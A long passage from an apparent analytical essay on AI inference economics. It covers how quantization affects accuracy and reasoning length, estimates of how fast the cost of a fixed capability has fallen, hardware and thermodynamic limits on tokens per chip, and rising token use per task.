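Much of the extra text that quantized models write is useless. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. One 3-bit quantization method cut its score from 85.6% to 47.0% and made its reasoning 4.5 times as long. In 52% of its failures, the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Making several quantized models less likely to write words such as "wait" and "but" shortened their reasoning by 12% to 23% on average, usually with no loss of accuracy.

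Small distilled models also use more tokens when they fail. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that their wrong answers take 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as their right ones, so w tends to rise when q drops.

### Faults in live services

The same model can perform differently from one host to another. Moonshot AI publishes a test that sends identical requests to its own Kimi service and to other hosts of the model, then compares the tool calls. In early results, several hosts produced many calls in an invalid format. Moonshot's advice to them included using the right software versions and enforcing the format, so low-precision numbers were not the only possible cause.

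Anthropic described three faults of its own in September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's evaluations missed the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, much as the error limit hid Gemma's bad calls. A change that saves computing power could similarly lower quality for weeks before anyone noticed.

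### The discount on extra speed

If compression makes a chip s times as fast, the number of finished tasks per chip changes by

s × (q after / q before) / (w after / w before)

Lian and colleagues measured both q and w on a test of multi-turn tool use, so we can calculate how much of a speedup is left. The last column assumes that compression doubles τ.

| Model | Weights | Success | Reasoning tokens per task | Finished tasks per chip |
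|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 bits | 52.1% | 6,556 | 1× |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 bits | 50.9% | 7,425 | 1.7× |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 bits | 31.4% | 7,455 | 1.1× |
| Qwen3-30B | 16 bits | 55.9% | 5,351 | 1× |
| Qwen3-30B | 4 bits | 54.1% | 5,488 | 1.9× |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 bits | 47.3% | 6,611 | 1.4× |

These tasks take only seven or eight tool calls. Longer tasks have more chances for a damaging error. Suppose compression halves the compute needed for each step but raises the step's failure rate from 0.5% to 1%. If one failed step ruins the task, a task of n steps succeeds with probability 0.995^n before compression and 0.99^n after it.

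| Steps in the task | Success before | Success after | Finished tasks per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 90% | 1.9× |
| 50 | 78% | 61% | 1.6× |
| 100 | 61% | 37% | 1.2× |
| 138 | 50% | 25% | 1.0× |
| 200 | 37% | 13% | 0.7× |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that every attempt runs to the end, and that someone notices each failure without using extra resources. If the compressed model also writes 10% more tokens, the gain at 100 steps falls from 1.2 to 1.1.

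Restarting failed tasks from the beginning doesn't change these ratios. The compressed model needs an average of 2.7 attempts to finish a 100-step task and the original needs 1.7, so the compressed model still finishes 1.2 times as many tasks per chip. Checking each step and redoing only the failed ones preserves nearly all of the gain from compression. Even if each check takes a tenth as much compute as one of the original model's steps, the compressed model finishes 1.8 times as many tasks per chip.

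Checking only at the end can make the compressed model more expensive to use than the original. If each check costs half as much as a 100-step run of the original model, a finished task costs about 10% more with the compressed model, because the operator pays for more checks on failed attempts. Expensive checks are hard to avoid when there is no automatic test. Wu and colleagues found that compressed models often remain confident in answers that compression has made wrong, so an operator can't rely on the model's confidence to find failures.

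Real errors are not independent either. An agent that corrects half of its mistakes without extra compute would gain 1.6 times at 100 steps instead of 1.2. Some of Gemma's extra failures came in conversations that would have failed anyway, which also makes the loss smaller than the formula predicts. But if a model fails at a step because of a persistent weakness, it will probably fail there again when it retries. It is unclear whether 4-bit agents are worse at recovering. At both precisions, Gemma completed 55% of the conversations that had at least one failed call. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models on twenty tasks, and for one of the models, which version did better depended on the wording of the prompt.

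## How fast the cost of a fixed capability has fallen

A test of a single technique shows its effect on one model and one kind of chip. To measure the combined effect of all the techniques, researchers track the fixed-capability cost, the cost of reaching a given score or doing a given task. In early 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question, according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). The cost per question fell roughly 725-fold.

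The average price customers pay per token is a different measure, because it also changes when customers switch models. Fortune (2026) reports that American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, 41% less than in March. Some of that fall may come from customers choosing cheaper models, since the share of usage going to the most advanced models dropped from 53% to 45% in about a month.

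### What a price contains

Let h be the cost of running a chip for one second, and m the seller's markup, meaning the price divided by the cost. A chip does τ × q / w seconds of usable human-equivalent work per second, so one second of such work has the price

price = m × h × w / (τ × q)

New chips produce more tokens per dollar, which lowers h/τ. Competition lowers m. Better serving software raises τ on existing chips, and better models can raise τ or q or lower w. If hardware stops improving, only better serving software and better models can add AI workers. Competition can still make AI cheaper for customers by reducing profit, but it does not make chips faster.

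Markups are hard to observe. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, notes that DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, when OpenAI charged $15 for o1, and concludes that o1's price reflected market power rather than cost. R1 may also have been much cheaper to run, and outsiders can't separate the two explanations because OpenAI has not published o1's size.

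### The MIT estimate

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT, 2026; first posted in November 2025) is the most careful attempt to separate these sources. It uses archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, taking the lowest price that any provider offered for each model. Multiplying these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's benchmark tests gave the cost of running the whole benchmark. The dataset has 138 points from 93 models for GPQA Diamond, but only 21 points from 19 models for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering.

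For each benchmark they fitted the equation

ln(cost) = b₀ + b₁ × ln(s / (1 − s)) + b₂ × t

where s is the share of questions a model gets right and t is the time in years. The cost of a given score then falls by a factor of e^(−b₂) each year. Their main results cover only best-value models, leaving out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost. The table gives the yearly factors with 90% intervals.

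| Benchmark | All best-value models | Open models only | Open models, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | Too few models | Too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize these results as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with technical progress other than hardware accounting for a factor of about 3 a year. They use open models to remove the effect of competition. Anyone can host an open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it.

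To remove hardware gains, they divided by 1.43, the factor for a 30% yearly fall in cost. But the trend they cite is a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 would leave 3.5 for science and 3.6 for mathematics, a small change compared with the width of the intervals.

The choice of models matters more. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open models instead of only the best-value ones, the cost of a given GPQA score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would explain. They suggest that developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed. Counting only the best-value models is reasonable, since an operator with a fixed stock of chips would also pick them, but the resulting threefold figure describes the most efficient models and not the typical one. The interval for software engineering, the benchmark closest to paid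 work, is wide enough to include no progress.

Models improved more slowly when the cost of running them was held constant. If a best-value model scored 50% on GPQA, its successor a year later would score about 79% on the overall trend, but only about 66% if it cost the same to run. Holding cost constant made less difference in mathematics and software. The cost of running whichever model scored highest rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

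### Why estimates range from 2 to 900

Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI (2025) found that the price of a fixed capability fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. They chose several scores on each of six benchmarks and tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached each score.

The steepest trends come from very few models over short periods. For example, the lowest price for matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA fell from $6.00 to $0.18 per million tokens in under eight months, based on four successively cheaper models. That is a 33-fold fall, or about 250-fold if the same rate continued for a full year. Gundlach and colleagues had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

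Price per token also doesn't account for changes in the number of tokens used, which is why Cottier and colleagues left out reasoning models. Epoch AI's later article on inference costs gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. Between April and December 2025, the output needed to score about 27% fell from 43 million tokens to 5 million, but each token cost nearly three times as much. The total cost therefore fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. From evidence of this kind, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year.

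The price of reaching a given benchmark score can also fall without useful work becoming cheaper. If developers train a small model on the test questions, or on material chosen to resemble them, its score rises more than its general ability. Cottier and colleagues noted that training on such similar material seemed to have become more common since 2024. All estimates based on benchmarks share this problem, so they probably overstate how fast costs have fallen.

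Epoch AI's newest estimate is that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen 13-fold per year since 2023 (Roodman 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that this cost has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing and four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing.

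The 13-fold figure reflects hardware gains and competition as well as better software. In the MIT results, the factor for all best-value models is 1.15 times that for open models in science and 2.5 times in mathematics. Dividing 13 by these ratios to remove the effect of competition, and by 1.3 to remove hardware gains, leaves a factor of about 4 to 9. The correction is rough because the benchmarks and periods differ, but it suggests that software may have improved somewhat faster than threefold a year.

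Du found much slower declines. Prices halved every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years among mid-tier models, or fell by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 a year. But Du mostly sorted models into tiers by price. When a capability that cost $30 per million tokens becomes available for 15 cents, it moves from the top tier to the bottom one, and neither tier's trend includes the whole fall. The fitted curves also explain only 19% and 31% of the variation in price.

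Du attributes practically all of the cost reduction to software and model design, and none to hardware. The software and design share is whatever the measured inputs don't explain, so it can include thinner profit margins. Du's own analysis finds that competition became the main cause of price cuts in May 2024. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* also finds an irregular price trend around that month, and finds that prices fell less and more uniformly among open models.

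Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four estimates into a rate of about 2.5 times a year, to use in a model of automated AI research. Half the weight goes to the MIT figure of 3.2 for open models in science. The other half is split equally among three estimates of training efficiency:

- The compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level fell 2.7-fold a year from 2012 to 2023.
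- For image recognition, the yearly factor was 2.5.
- Counting only language-model innovations that help equally at every scale, it was about 1.1.

The MIT figure has so much weight in Tadepalli's rate that the rate does not independently confirm it. Tadepalli's range is 1.5 to 7.5 times a year.

| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Price per token at a fixed score | 9 to 900 |
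| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Rough judgment from several examples | 5 to 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark | 5 to 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, adjusted | The same without competition or hardware | About 3 |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four efficiency estimates | 2.5 |
| Du | Price per token within a price tier | 1.6 to 1.9 |

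The adjusted MIT figure is the most relevant for a fixed stock of chips because it covers both chip time per token and the number of tokens. A threefold fall in cost would therefore triple N, the number of AI workers the chips can run, for work at that level. A range of 1.5 to 9 seems fair given the evidence.

### Why separate gains do not multiply

Multiplying the gains from individual techniques overstates their combined gain, because many of them relieve the same bottleneck. In the earlier example of an ideal GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6, the decode time for B users is the longer of the data movement time, 868 + 0.5B milliseconds, and the arithmetic time, about 0.3B milliseconds.

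Suppose developers store each KV cache in a quarter of the bytes. Data movement falls to 868 + 0.125B, and the arithmetic stays the same. Speculative decoding with four drafted tokens and an 80% acceptance rate divides all the data movement by 3.4 but multiplies the arithmetic by 1.5. For decode alone, output rises by these factors:

| Users in the batch | Smaller caches | Speculation | The two gains multiplied | Both techniques together |
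|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.04× | 3.4× | 3.5× | 3.5× |
| 1,000 | 1.4× | 3.1× | 4.2× | 3.1× |
| 10,000 | 2.0× | 1.3× | 2.6× | 1.3× |

With 10,000 users and the original caches, data movement takes 5.9 seconds and arithmetic takes 3. Smaller caches cut data movement to 2.1 seconds, so arithmetic becomes the limit on decoding speed. Adding speculative decoding then raises arithmetic to 4.5 seconds and lowers output by a third, so the operator is better off without it.

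Merging cache entries, as DeepSeek-V4 does, would also reduce the arithmetic, about two thirds of which is attention. With 10,000 users, merging every four entries into one would raise output to 2.8 times the original, and speculative decoding would add only 2% more. If the rack also handles prefill, it is compute-bound above about 1,100 users even with the original caches. Beyond that point, neither speculative decoding nor storing the caches in fewer bytes raises output.

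Losses of quality can also add up, since quantizing a small distilled model usually lowers q by more than quantizing its teacher would.

### Which gains can come again

A yearly rate suggests a process that can continue, but many of the gains behind it can happen only once.

| Source of the gain | Can it recur? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinner margins | No | Prices reach the cost of running the model |
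| Going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights | No | Only two halvings remain, and both reduce quality |
| Fuller batches | No | Arithmetic, memory or the speed users need |
| Tuning software to a chip | Only when model designs change | The chip's peak speed |
| Speculative decoding | Slightly, with better drafters | Spare arithmetic capacity |
| Smaller caches and sparser experts | Perhaps a few more times | Arithmetic for caches, memory for experts |
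| Better training of small models | Probably | Model size, training text and compute |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* classes quantization, speculative decoding and hardware-specific tuning as optimizations, which take a lot of work but always have a limit. Some of the threefold yearly gain probably also came from fuller batches. As demand for open models grew, hosts could spread the cost of each chip over more users, which lowered prices without any new technique. This gain would not be available on chips that are already busy all day.

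Better training is the source of cost reductions most likely to recur. DeepSeek credits it for V4.1-Flash coming close to the larger V4-Pro on most tests about five months later. But as Epoch AI points out, models below a certain size probably can't gain strong general abilities as agents through any amount of distillation.

The price data suggest that gains slow as a capability gets older. In the MIT study, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest GPQA scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest, or about 1.2- to 1.3-fold after excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. Cottier and colleagues' data show a similar slowdown for GPT-3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The price of matching that score fell 300-fold in the two years to December 2023, then about threefold more by October 2024. No cheaper model appeared in their data up to February 2025.

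Costs tend to fall fastest in the first years after a capability appears, although Cottier and colleagues also found that prices at many older levels of performance fell faster after January 2024. If the best models stopped improving, fewer capabilities would be in those early years, so costs would probably fall more slowly on average.

### Progress without new chips

All these estimates come from a period when laboratories had more chips and researchers every year. No one has observed how fast efficiency improves when computing power stops growing, so the evidence for that case is indirect.

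The MIT figure counts savings from overtraining and distillation as technical progress, so part of the measured progress came from extra training. Laboratories with a fixed stock of chips could not keep raising their training compute as quickly.

Researchers also need chips for experiments. Tadepalli cites Whitfill and Wu, who estimated how easily AI companies can substitute research staff for computing power. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is zero if the two are useful only in fixed proportions and above one if either can largely replace the other. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted all research computing, which implies that more researchers could make up for a lack of new chips. But it was about zero when they considered experiments at the scale of the largest models, which implies that additional researchers would soon run out of useful experiments to run.

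As an intermediate case, suppose that, in the long run, efficiency improves in proportion to the growth of research inputs, with computing power counting for two thirds and staff for one third. Tadepalli cites figures in which spending on computing grew 3.7-fold a year and OpenAI's staff about 2.3-fold. If staff kept growing at that rate but computing stayed fixed, the combined inputs would grow a quarter as fast in logarithmic terms. Efficiency gains would then gradually slow from 2.5-fold a year to about 1.25-fold. Over five years, the faster rate multiplies N by about 100 and the slower one by 3.

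Evidence on the scale of training also suggests a slowdown. Tadepalli cites a study that retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Innovations that help more as training runs get larger contributed a factor of about 2,700, and only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. If training runs stopped growing, the existing innovations would stop gaining value from scale. This finding concerns training, so it applies to inference only where better training makes smaller models possible.

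A freeze would hurt research on small models less than any other research. A laboratory with a million H100s for research could repeat V4.1-Flash's main training run about 4,400 times a year, by the earlier estimate of the run's size. Most tests of new data or training methods need far less computing power than one such run. Testing changes to serving software takes even less, since engineers can do it on a single rack. The freeze would mainly prevent laboratories from testing ideas at larger scales than they had already reached.

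## Physical and information-theoretic limits

However good software and models become, a fixed stock of chips can produce only a limited number of tokens. The chips' arithmetic speed sets the tightest limit, and thermodynamics sets a much looser one. The number of facts a model has to store limits how small it can be.

### The ceiling of existing chips

A model with P active parameters needs about 2P operations per token, so hardware that does F operations a second can process at most

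tokens per second = F / 2P

A GB200 rack does 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, and Kimi K2.6 requires 64 billion operations per token. The rack can therefore process at most about 11 million tokens a second, counting input and output. By the same formula, the 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could process at most about 660 billion tokens a second. Larger batches and better scheduling cannot raise these limits as long as the model does the same arithmetic for every token.

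Epoch AI estimates that a real rack produces 400,000 output tokens a second. Each output token comes with eight input tokens, so the rack processes 3.6 million tokens a second in total, about a third of the maximum given by the formula. But the formula leaves out attention. Including it lowers the maximum to the earlier figure of about 770,000 output tokens a second, less than twice Epoch AI's estimate.

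The software of early 2026 left more room for improvement. In SemiAnalysis' April tests, each rack produced about 100,000 output tokens a second, so the maximum was nearly eight times as high. But the number format may make part of that margin unattainable. With the 16-bit activations that Moonshot chose for Kimi, arithmetic runs at a quarter of the 4-bit speed and the ceiling falls to 2.8 million tokens a second. A rack could reach Epoch AI's estimate only with a version of the model whose activations use fewer bits.

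Operators can exceed the limit of 770,000 output tokens a second by reusing caches instead of recomputing input. With no prefill, the rated memory bandwidth would cap output at 2 million tokens a second, or about 600,000 at the 30% efficiency of real racks.

Developers can also reduce the arithmetic each token requires. For eight input tokens and one output token, Kimi needs 576 billion operations outside attention. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which activates 8 billion parameters in prefill and 16 billion in decode, needs 160 billion, so its ceiling is 3.6 times as high at the same arithmetic speed. Each further halving of the active parameters would double the ceiling, so the long-run limit for a fixed stock of chips depends on the least arithmetic a capable model needs.

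### Landauer's bound

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information must release heat. Before an erasure, a bit may be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is 0 in either case, so the memory has half as many possible states. Its entropy, which measures the number of possible states, has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. At temperature T, this takes heat of at least

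E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.87 × 10^−21 joules. *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) describes an experiment that came close to this minimum when erasing a bit stored in the position of a tiny particle held by laser light.

Chips use vastly more. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collected typical figures for current hardware:

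| Operation | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 10^−16 to 10^−13 | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 1.5 × 10^−13 | 50 million |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 6 × 10^−13 | 200 million |
| Reading one bit from memory | 5 × 10^−12 | 1.7 billion |

Moving data takes more energy than calculating with it. Reading a 4-bit weight from memory takes about 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while multiplying and adding with it once at 16 bits takes 0.3 picojoules. The two amounts of energy are equal only when each weight is used for about 67 tokens per read. *Any-Rate* (2026) estimates that when a specialized chip runs an 8-billion-parameter model for a single user, arithmetic accounts for at most 0.2% of the energy.

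The theoretical minimum energy per token depends on which bit erasures one counts. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, count about 12 bits per token, which gives 3.4 × 10^−20 joules. They estimate actual energy use at 1.8 joules, about 5 × 10^19 times as much. But 12 bits is roughly the information in the finished token, and today's chips erase far more bits than that to compute it. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) assumes 16 erased bits for each of the 2P operations, which gives 2.9 × 10^−9 joules for a model with P = 32 billion active parameters. A real model of that size uses about 0.15 joules per token, or 50 million times this minimum.

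Computation could in principle use less energy than even the larger minimum, because Landauer's bound applies only to steps that lose information. A number multiplied by a fixed weight can be recovered from the result, so in principle the multiplication needs almost no energy. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) makes this calculation for a model with one parameter, and notes that rounding the result can lose information and so bring back some of the energy requirement.

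### How much conventional chips could improve

Ho and colleagues estimated how energy-efficient ordinary chip technology could become. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them. For each quantity, such as voltage or wire length, they sampled at random from a range between today's trends and the most optimistic plausible value. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. If energy grows with the square of the number of bits, as they assumed, this equals about 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times what an H100 achieves.

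The estimate's standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, or roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100. It excludes analog and optical computing, chips that calculate inside their memory, and reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy used in each switching operation.

A fixed stock of chips cannot use any of this room for improvement. An H100 at full speed uses about 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation, some 15 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing 16 bits, and software can do little to change that. The 207-fold improvement would require new chips. Existing chips would reach their maximum arithmetic speed long before Landauer's bound limited them.

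### Energy per token

Energy can still limit a fixed stock if operators cannot power all of it. *Position* (2026), a paper that treats inference as the conversion of energy into tokens, gives output as the smaller of two limits. Leaving out idle time, they are

tokens per second = min(operations per second / operations per token, watts / joules per token)

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu et al., 2026) measured energy use for 46 models. Qwen 3 32B used 0.15 joules per token on a B200 when it served 512 conversations at once. On reasoning tasks, its longer answers filled the memory and limited the batch to 128 conversations, and energy use rose to 0.31 joules per token. Across models, larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five.

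These figures cover only the GPUs. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a whole two-GPU server and found that components other than the GPUs used 41% to 45% of the energy. With many simultaneous requests, a 27-billion-parameter model used 0.92 joules per output token. A single programming agent on the same server used 58 joules per output token, because no other requests shared the weights, its context kept growing, and the server still drew power while the agent ran tests and other tools. A large operator avoids most of this waste by running many agents together.

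At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centers had about 1.1 kilowatts of capacity per H100-equivalent. At the earlier estimate of 460 tokens a second, that is about 2.4 joules per token.

Methods that raise throughput usually save energy as well. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, fitted the energy per output token in decode with

energy = c + a × (weight bytes / B) + b × (cache bytes) + p × t

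where B is the number of requests in the batch, t is the time per token across the whole batch, and the other letters are constants for a given model and machine. In tests on new workloads, the formula was within 4% of the measured energy. Quantization reduces the weight bytes, compressed attention reduces the cache bytes, and anything that raises throughput reduces t.

A power shortage need not reduce output proportionally. Luo and colleagues lowered each GPU's power limit from 600 to 400 watts and found no loss of speed when serving a single request, because memory bandwidth was the bottleneck. At 300 watts, speed fell to a third. Owners of scarce chips would also have good reason to keep them running, because electricity costs much less than the hardware. By Ho and colleagues' figures, five years of power for an H100 cost about $3,000 when the chip itself cost $30,000.

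### How much a model can remember

A model's parameters have to store everything it knows without looking it up. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this capacity in *Physics of Language Models* by training models on invented biographies. They drew each attribute at random from a list of known length, so they could count the information exactly. A birth date had 67,200 possible values, which is 16 bits. Adding the birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun brought the total to about 48 bits per person.

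Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, or the facts about one person, excluding the name, per 24 parameters. The figure was similar across the common designs they tested. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts per layer stored only 1.3 times less per parameter, although each token used less than a tenth of the parameters. At 2 bits each, 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

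Models store less in ordinary training. Capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times in training. It fell by a further factor of 20 when seven eighths of the training text consisted of useless facts that rarely recurred. Adding a special token to the start of every useful passage reduced that loss to a factor of two. Better-organized training text could fit more knowledge into the same parameters.

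In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random sequences of tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so their figure measures raw storage, while the biographies measure storage of facts expressed in varied English sentences. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored no additional data. Both studies give lower bounds on capacity, since training may not find the best possible weights.

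These measurements imply a limit on how far quantization can shrink a model. If Kimi K2.6 held 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, its trillion parameters would contain 2 trillion bits, which need at least 250 gigabytes in any format. The model now takes up 500 gigabytes, so compression could at most halve its size without losing facts. Nobody knows how much knowledge the model holds, and if it holds less than this, it could shrink further.

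Actual low-bit models fall well short of this limit. Allen-Zhu and Li found no loss of capacity at 8 bits, but rounding to 4 bits after training cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained small models with low-bit weights from the start. Under the usual learning-rate schedule, a ternary model with 50 million parameters kept only 6% of the capacity of a 16-bit one. As the learning rate fell, larger ternary models lost much of what they had stored earlier in training. Lowering the rate only in the last tenth of training raised the 50-million-parameter model's capacity to about a quarter of the 16-bit model's, so unstable training had caused much of the loss.

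The ternary model kept a quarter of the knowledge in a tenth of the memory, or 2.5 times as much per gigabyte as at 16 bits. A 4-bit model with 25 million parameters kept 58% in a quarter of the memory, or 2.3 times as much per gigabyte. Going from 4 bits to ternary weights therefore barely increases the knowledge stored per gigabyte, and the ternary model needs over twice as many parameters to hold the same facts. Models with billions of parameters may behave differently. The one larger test here, *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026), converted a model with 0.75 billion parameters and found that it lost much of its specialist knowledge, but the conversion used very little training.

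Small models face the same limit on stored facts, and better training has not visibly raised it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compares 100 open models by release date and finds no significant rise in factual knowledge at a given size. If factual knowledge per parameter had doubled every three and a half months, as general ability per parameter has, it would have risen about ten times as much as the paper measured.

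### Knowledge and computation

A model can look up facts it does not store, but searching and reading take extra tokens. For V4.1-Flash, reading a 2,000-token article takes as much arithmetic as writing 1,000 tokens, excluding attention. This adds little computation for an occasional fact, but a lot for a doctor's or lawyer's assistant that needs background knowledge at every step. The model must also store enough knowledge to search for the right thing.

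Experiments with looped models, which run each token through the same layers several times, show that storage and computation are separate resources. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that making four passes improved reasoning but left storage capacity at about 2 bits per parameter. In *CHASE* (2026), a four-layer model that made one pass through its layers solved 37% of the hardest problems in an artificial arithmetic task, and one that made six passes solved 99%. A small model could thus reason well without storing much knowledge, but the extra passes require arithmetic capacity that a busy rack is already using.

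No one has proved a useful minimum for the amount of computation needed to generate a token. In an article on the economics of running many copies of one model, Epoch AI suggests that an original token must take at least about one operation. Kimi uses 64 billion, so this bound rules out almost no improvement in efficiency. Proving a stronger bound would require showing that no possible program, including those nobody has thought of, could use fewer operations. The proof would also have to account for storage, because looking up answers in a table takes hardly any arithmetic. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a table covering every possible 20-token question would need 10^100 entries, which is impossible, but a program could still combine storage and calculation in many other ways.

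### The brain as a comparison

By the estimates below, AI models already use about as much energy per token as the brain and much less computation, though people often use the brain to argue that AI could become far more efficient. The brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026). At the speed of thought used earlier, 8.4 tokens a second, it uses 2.4 joules per token, the same as the estimate for OpenAI's service. If Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 operations a second is right, the brain also does about 120 trillion operations per token, nearly 2,000 times as many as Kimi.

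The comparison depends heavily on its units. A token of human thought may accomplish more than a token from a model, and much of the brain's activity goes to seeing, moving and running the body. Operations in brains and on chips also differ. Litowitz and colleagues cite John von Neumann's 1950s estimate that a neuron uses about 10^−10 joules per operation, 100,000 times less than a vacuum tube. A chip now uses about 700 times less energy for a 16-bit operation than von Neumann estimated for a neuron's operation, but that doesn't mean chips think 700 times as efficiently.

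At best, the brain shows that the right kind of machine can do human-level work on 20 watts. Another machine might need even less. Chips like the H100 and GB200 might need more, even with better software, because they have to fetch their weights from separate memory whatever program they run, while the brain stores its memories in the same connections that do its processing.

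## Rising token use per task

Getting more tokens out of each chip adds AI workers only if the work doesn't also take more tokens. Models now often reason at length before they answer, and agents may work for hours on one task. So w, the number of tokens needed per second of human work, could rise while engineers raise throughput, τ.

### Rebound when chips are fixed

Rebound is the share of an efficiency gain that increased use offsets. The economist William Stanley Jevons described an extreme case in 1865. Steam engines needed much less coal than before to do the same work, yet Britain burned more coal because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. When using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption, economists call it Jevons's paradox.

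When all the chips in a fixed stock are busy, extra demand raises the price of chip time, because owners cannot add supply the way Britain could dig more coal. Suppose better software doubles the work each chip can do, and customers want four times as much work whenever its price halves. If owners could add chips at the old cost, the price of work would halve and customers would need twice as many chips, as in Jevons's paradox. With a fixed number of chips, customers can get only twice as much work, so competition among them keeps the price from falling by more than about 30%. Each chip then does twice the work at about 70% of the old price, so its rent rises by about 40%. If customers wanted only 40% more work when the price halved, the rent would fall by about half.

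A higher w reduces N. If τ rises tenfold and w fourfold, N rises by 10/4, or 2.5 times. The 5 million workers in the first example of the formula would become 12.5 million, compared with 50 million if w had stayed the same. The extra tokens may still be worth using. If they raise the usable share from 0.5 to 0.9, N rises from 12.5 million to 22.5 million.

### Longer reasoning, larger tasks and more users

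Total token use can grow because models reason longer about the same task, take on larger tasks, or have more users. Only longer reasoning reduces N. The table starts with a one-hour task that takes 360,000 tokens and chips that produce a billion tokens a second. It assumes that all the work succeeds.

| Change | Tokens per task | w | AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360,000 | 100 | 10 million |
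| Four times as much reasoning on the same task | 1.44 million | 400 | 2.5 million |
| Four-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks | 1.44 million | 100 | 10 million |
| Four times as many users | 360,000 | 100 | 10 million, shared among more users |

Ryan Greenblatt's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Redwood Research, 2026) separates longer reasoning from larger tasks as causes of rising token use. An agent that uses eight times as many tokens on an eight-hour task as on a one-hour task still costs the same fraction of a human wage, because a person also takes eight times as long. Greenblatt uses "inference scaling" only for gains that come from spending a larger fraction of that wage. Those gains run out when the AI costs as much as the person, while agents can keep taking on longer tasks at a constant fraction.

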